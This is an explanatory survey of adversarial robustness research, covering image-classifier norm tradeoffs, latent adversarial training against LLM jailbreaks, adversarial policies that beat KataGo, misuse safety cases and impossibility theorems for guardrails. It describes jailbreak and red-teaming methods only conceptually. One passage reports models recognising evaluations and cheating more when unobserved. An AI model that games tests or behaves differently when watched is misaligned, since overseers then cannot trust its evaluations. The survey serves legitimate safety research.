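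The $L_\infty$-trained digit network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks small changes, but it also masks the gradient that some attacks use to choose how to change the image. Under $L_1$ attacks, the network kept 66.9% accuracy against a gradient-based attack but only 15.0% against one that used only the network's predictions. The network was therefore not robust to $L_1$ attacks, and the gradient-based attack had missed many of the changes that fool it.

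Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some tasks, a classifier can't be robust to perturbations under one norm and also robust to those under another. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features lean slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. Their sum then has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

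An $L_\infty$ attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can take an input labelled +1 and lower its weak features until they match those of an input labelled −1. Its strong feature still usually points to +1. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can take an input labelled −1 and reverse its strong feature. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but have different labels. A classifier's error rates on them therefore add up to at least 100%, so its average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

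Tramèr and Boneh offer the artificial task as a simple model of the superficial patterns that networks learn. Their result doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable for real images. The attacks in the task erase the evidence, so no one could label the altered inputs, whereas people can usually still label a noisy or rotated photograph.

Networks trained on several attacks are also less accurate when the attacker combines them. A digit network trained on both $L_\infty$ changes and rotations kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker chose one or the other for each image. When the attacker combined weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

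### Attacks held back for testing

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark from six attacks that developers were not supposed to train on. They included simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to the compressed form of an image. The score for each attack is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the tested network at strength }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on that attack, at strength }k}$$

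A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well as networks trained on the attack itself.

An undefended network averaged 14.0 on the six attacks. Training against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4 brightness steps out of 255 raised this to 42.3, so a good deal of robustness carried over. But when Kang and colleagues raised the training limit to 32 steps, the average fell to 31.8, even though the score against $L_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Anyone who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would have thought the network trained with the 32-step limit was better.

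The best network trained on $L_2$ attacks averaged 50.7. Training on both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks took twice as much computation and raised the average to only 50.9. The scores may slightly understate robustness, because some of the strongest distortions could confuse people too. *MultiRobustBench*, published in 2023, extended this kind of test to nine types of attack at 20 strengths.

### A distance learned by a neural network

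Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the separate norms with one distance closer to human vision. Their distance, called LPIPS, compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes two pictures. Each layer of the classifier produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. The method scales every list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is then

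$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

For a layer with one position and two activations, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is about 0.28. Doubling both activations in either pair does not change the distance.

To compare LPIPS distance with human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an attacked version for one second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether the images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. This supports LPIPS as a measure of how noticeable an attack is on average, but it could still be wrong for individual images. The study also didn't test whether people thought the original label still fitted the attacked image.

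The team then trained a network on attacks limited in LPIPS distance and tested it on five other kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet. A network with ordinary training got 89.1% of the unaltered images right, but at most 2.4% under any of the attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Compression | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Strongest LPIPS attack |
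|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS attacks | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training protected against a much broader range of attacks than training on either norm did. On CIFAR-10, a perceptually trained network reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of the narrower attacks in the test, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on all of those attacks.

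In the last column, an attack that searched the whole LPIPS region reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%, so even inside the region used for training, the network was robust mainly to attacks that explored only part of that region. Nearly every image that the $L_2$ or warping attack could break was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack. The success on "unseen" attacks therefore came mostly from training on a larger region that already contained them.

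A better learned distance might help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always followed human labels would already solve the classification task, so finding one is at least as hard as solving that task.

### Training on a language model's activations

Text can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, and searching for texts that attack a language model is slow. So in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) changed the model's internal activations during training instead of its input. The hope, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, is that such changes might activate hidden failures for which no one has an example input.

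Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the changes at particular harmful answers. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a request $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns activations into an answer. For a harmful request, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

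$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then adjusts the model so that it refuses despite $\delta$. In practice, the attacker changed four layers at once. The threat model is again a norm ball, but inside the model. As with the boxes inside guardrail classifiers, an attacker's text may produce activations outside the ball, so the method gives no guarantee and needs testing with real attacks.

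Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 with five kinds of automated jailbreak. The attacks' average success rate was 21.8% on the original model, 7.2% after ordinary training to refuse, and 2.2% after latent training. The success rate of the most successful attack fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. These improvements can't be attributed to latent training alone, because the final model was also trained on changes to the numbers that represent its input words.

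On Llama 2, the method did at least as well on all but one measure as a defence trained on attack texts, which needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. The reported attack success rates may be too high, since the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" flagged by the judge were false alarms. But they still found working jailbreaks by hand, so the good results on five automated attacks did not extend to everything a person might write.

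*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model and an attacking model against each other, then tested the defended model against other attacks. The success rates of two attacks that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of a third, which doesn't aim for readable text, fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training had focused on readable attacks, so protection carried over best to similar ones. A rival defence did slightly better against the third attack, at 23.4%, but much worse against the other two.

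### From automated attackers to people

Few studies directly measure whether protection from automated attacks carries over to human attackers, partly because large-scale testing by people is expensive. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that this protection did not carry over to people who attack over several turns of conversation. When Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, people also succeeded where an automated search had failed.

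However, automated attacks sometimes outperform manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at a set of AI security challenges. Approaches that used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they were tried on, compared with 47.6% for manual approaches. Only a few percent of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with.

Human and automated attackers are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues note that entrants to an open competition range from beginners to experts, so an average can make human attackers look weak. A program may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person makes one. The safest reading is that each kind of attacker finds failures the other misses, so a low success rate for one doesn't remove the need to test with the other.

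### Go programs

When a defence for a language model fails, part of the difficulty may be that no one can define a harmful output precisely. The board game Go doesn't have this difficulty, because the attacker may make any legal move and a program can calculate who won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights.

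The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Once KataGo had a simple rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

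This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo plays far above human level. At ten million steps, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a new version running at only 32 search steps. After further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 steps. The 50 losses were good evidence of how the original attacker performed against the new version, but little evidence of how it would perform after more training.

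In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated between training the program and training its attacker, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's usual design caused the vulnerability.

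| Program | Search steps per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New non-cyclic attack | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attack | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Attacker from the ninth round | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained cyclic attack | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% |

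The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. The program from the final round also beat all the attackers it had trained against. But of the attackers that defeated it, the ninth-round attacker needed only about 26% of the computation used to train the program, and the other needed under 5%.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the same trick, with changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it that hardly matter to a human player. The programs had learned to handle the examples they saw but not the general rule, which amateurs learn easily.

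No one disputes who won these games, so ambiguous judging can't explain the failures. Poor average performance can't explain them either, since KataGo plays far better than any human. A precise definition of failure makes robustness easier to measure but doesn't ensure that robustness to one attack carries over to others.

Tseng and colleagues are still somewhat hopeful. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore produce a much stronger program, and they suggest latent adversarial training as one option. They also note that their attackers always faced a frozen opponent, whereas a deployed program could keep learning while someone tried to exploit it.

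## Arguments from robustness results to claims about catastrophe

A robustness result concerns one system, one set of inputs and one definition of failure. Anyone who wants to conclude from it that a deployed AI system will not cause a catastrophe needs five further premises:

1. The inputs the system receives in use belong to the set that the result covers.
2. The definition of failure includes every catastrophe.
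3. The developer deploys the same system that the researchers tested.
4. The system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.
5. The failure rate that the result still allows is acceptable for the number of times people will use the system.

A mathematical proof needs these premises as much as a red-teaming result does.

### Differences between the test and deployment

Developers sometimes release one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such case. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Because the safeguards differ, red-teamers who fail to break Fable's have learned little about Mythos.

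A model can also change between its test and its release. In November, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published findings on the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, but it had made its observations in September on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Such changes could matter a good deal for robustness, since Franco's attack success rates differed widely between versions of Claude Fable.

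Even an identical system may behave differently when it suspects a test, and recent models often do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this suspicion appeared to influence a choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and criticises the company for not reporting how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the related model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

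Assuming that a system behaves the same in deployment as in testing is safer for unintended errors, like those of Redwood's injury classifier, than for deliberate harm, because a system that recognises tests can pass any number of them.

### Rare failures and many uses

If each use has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ uses is

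$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Number of uses | $p$ = 1 in a million | $p$ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 63% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 million uses, the probability of failure per use, $p$, has to be below about 1 in 10 billion. Showing that by random sampling would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

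If every use has a failure probability of at most $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is at most $np$, whether or not the uses are independent. The main difficulty is that a discovered attack changes $p$. Suppose ordinary use carries a total risk of 1% a year. If someone publishes an attack that works half the time, and ten people who want to cause a catastrophe each try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. If there is a 5% chance that someone publishes such an attack this year, the total risk is about 6%, and most of it comes from an attack that sampling ordinary use would not reveal.

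Shared attacks also weaken the case for adding more safeguards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that if two components fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. But if the attacks that get past one filter usually get past the other, the second adds little protection. Independence is a strong assumption for language models, given how often attacks from Gray Swan's contest worked on models from several companies.

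### From red-teaming hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, or that its safeguards have withstood red-teaming. The paper notes that red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

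Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one such argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

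Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice might make. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them, in any order and any wording, while the developer records how long this takes. Answers score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). When a red-teamer's account would have been banned, the developer leaves it open and adds the delay the ban would have caused, which a second team measures separately. The result is a curve $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

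An "uplift model" turns this curve into an estimate of harm. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a novice succeeds after $t$ days with an unprotected assistant, making $Q$ requests a day. With safeguards, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

The expected harm per year is then

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

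where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the average damage from a success, and $f_T$ describes how long novices keep trying. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected assistant and subtracts the value of $R$ without any assistant.

For example, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Nine in ten novices give up after 100 days, and the rest after 250. Each day of work requires five requests to the assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 0.3 days per request. Work that would take 40 days with an unprotected assistant therefore takes 100, and work that would take 100 days takes 250. The chances of success in the table are invented.

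| | Success within 100 days | Success within 250 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | $3.8 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | 15% | $120 million |
| Protected assistant | 1% | 5% | $28 million |

The protected assistant adds $24.2 million of expected damage a year, compared with $116.2 million for the unprotected one. Whether $24.2 million is acceptable depends on the threshold the developer chooses.

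### Which inputs are judgements

In the uplift model, the red team supplies only the evasion curve. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the novices' persistence and their chance of success without an assistant. They also use tests of the unprotected model to estimate how much that model would help novices. If 30% of novices in the example persisted for 250 days, the added damage would rise to $36.6 million with the same red-teaming results.

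The rest of the safety case also relies heavily on judgement. The table compares its evidence with the five premises.

| Premise | Evidence in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Inputs in use resemble those in the test | Experts consider the requests representative; the red team has more skill than novices and at least as many resources |
| The definition of failure is wide enough | Experts consider one route to harm the only one on which the assistant could raise risk above the threshold |
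| The deployed system is the tested one | The safeguards differ only in how often the developer patches them, and the developer commits to keeping them in place |
| The system behaves the same in tests | A model is unlikely to have goals that involve secretly helping novices, and models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The uplift model puts it below the threshold |

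The claim that models can't reliably fake good behaviour has become harder to defend since 2025, because recent models recognise tests more often. The argument about goals is still somewhat persuasive for this threat, but it would be much weaker in a safety case about harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative.

The uplift model also treats attempts as independent, which is wrong if novices share a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes the protection for everyone. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice who gains full access still has a lot of work to do. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of noticing the problem, and pays people to report jailbreaks. That leaves about two months for somebody to report the jailbreak.

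Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this plan can't work for harms that take only a few days, and they leave those harms to future work. They also describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model is still useful because people who disagree about the risk can use it to see which input they disagree about.

Some red-teaming results are also less reassuring under this model. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed seven hours to break one leading AI model. If each request after the first jailbreak took almost no extra effort, those seven hours would add only about one working day to a 100-day attempt. Novices would probably need longer, unless somebody gave them a jailbreak, and bans and repairs would slow them further.

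### Proofs about effects on the world

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone will never justify enough confidence in the most dangerous systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about similar roads, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

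"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. This proof would cover the effects of a model's outputs, whereas most of the certificates in earlier sections describe only how outputs relate to inputs.

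In one example, the specification for a self-driving car is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model includes the car's parts, other road users and the weather. During the journey, a monitor checks that the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, it hands control to a backup system with a smaller set of rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For the specification, the lowest level above having none is a group of people judging the system by intuition, and the highest is a complete formal account of everything people might want. They concede that even "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. A substitute that is easier to formalise may stop corresponding to harm once a capable system optimises for that substitute.

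Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the hard part is getting the world model and the specification, which better theorem-proving won't supply. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proofs showed that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but did not cover the landing itself. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

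Modeling biological harm would require far more detail. In 2022 an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a model needs accurate starting data as well as accurate laws, and that users can't easily check whether a proof describes the machine they are using. The user of a chatbot on a distant server would have to trust the developer, so a proof doesn't remove the need to show that the deployed system is the verified one.

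Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a per-step failure probability $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, the probability of no failure is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000 steps. This calculation makes the uncertainty explicit, but someone still has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$.

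Proponents of formal verification also reply that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because the system can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build such models, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true.

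A reader of Dickson's essay complained that it attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, because proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair defence of the narrower proofs. But an attacker might use a harmful sequence that isn't on the list, so such a proof relies on too narrow a definition of failure to support a general claim about catastrophe. Dickson's objection does apply to a broader aim he quotes from the paper, which is to keep the risk of harmful applications below a set bound.

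In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, which companies already need to sell a drug. This is a weaker demand than a proof, because drug makers get their bounds from trials on people.

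### What impossibility theorems leave possible

Other researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard can be perfect. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed such theorems and found that some are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

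$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Safety training makes the bad component's weight $\alpha$ very small. But a prompt changes the weights, and the theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

$\beta$ measures how easily text distinguishes the two components, and $\varepsilon$ is how close the behaviour must come to the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. If $\alpha$ is about two in a billion, $\beta$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the answer is 2.6 sentences. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds 0.7 of a sentence, and choosing the best of 16 responses adds less than 0.3.

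The theorem assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains easy to distinguish from the good one. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. They tested traits such as agreeableness rather than catastrophic behaviour. The theorem does not rule out removing a behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ is zero, or controlling the model's internal activations while it runs. Limiting prompt length would also work in principle, but a limit of two sentences would make most assistants useless.

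*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about filters outside the model. The first is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some language model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The second is that for any model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

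Both theorems are about specially constructed models, and the output theorem also uses a specially constructed measure of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may look contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, including a flaw that let an attacker steal over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their conclusion that external filters cannot make a system safe is stronger than what they prove. The proof rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but a developer needs only one that works for its own.

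A developer who relies on a filter still needs some reason to believe that the model isn't one of the bad cases, and that reason can't come from the filter. The theorems don't rule out safeguards that use the model's internal workings, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, and the prompt theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails and concludes that any fixed set of rules will let some forbidden prompts through. His proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits". This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer. But if a checker could prove the statement for a large enough $n$, a program of at most $n$ bits could search for the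 proof and output the prompt, which contradicts the statement.

Vassilev's proof doesn't support his conclusion about jailbreaks. A guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a guardrail that blocks every prompt stops every attack, though it is useless. His recommendation that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules is sensible even without the theorem, given that Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested.

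*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. If "dangerous" describes what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow all the others, because that would solve an undecidable problem. A finite blacklist can't block every dangerous program either, since there are infinitely many of them.

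A guardrail can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones. Similarly, interval bound propagation can withhold a certificate from a safe prediction. The theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that such a guardrail will leave some safe programs unapproved. Advocates of formal verification accept this limitation and propose designing programs whose safety is easy to prove, rather than verifying arbitrary programs.

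A developer can limit the harm a system can do by limiting what it can access. If an agent can pay only through a program that refuses transfers above $100, the developer can verify that short program and doesn't have to predict what the language model will request. The guarantee covers every prompt, including ones that jailbreak the model completely. But it covers only single payments, so the program would also need a daily limit to stop an agent from making thousands of small transfers. Access limits work less well when the harmful output is information, because an assistant that can answer a user's questions already has all the access it needs. The developer would then have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or restrict who can use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos.
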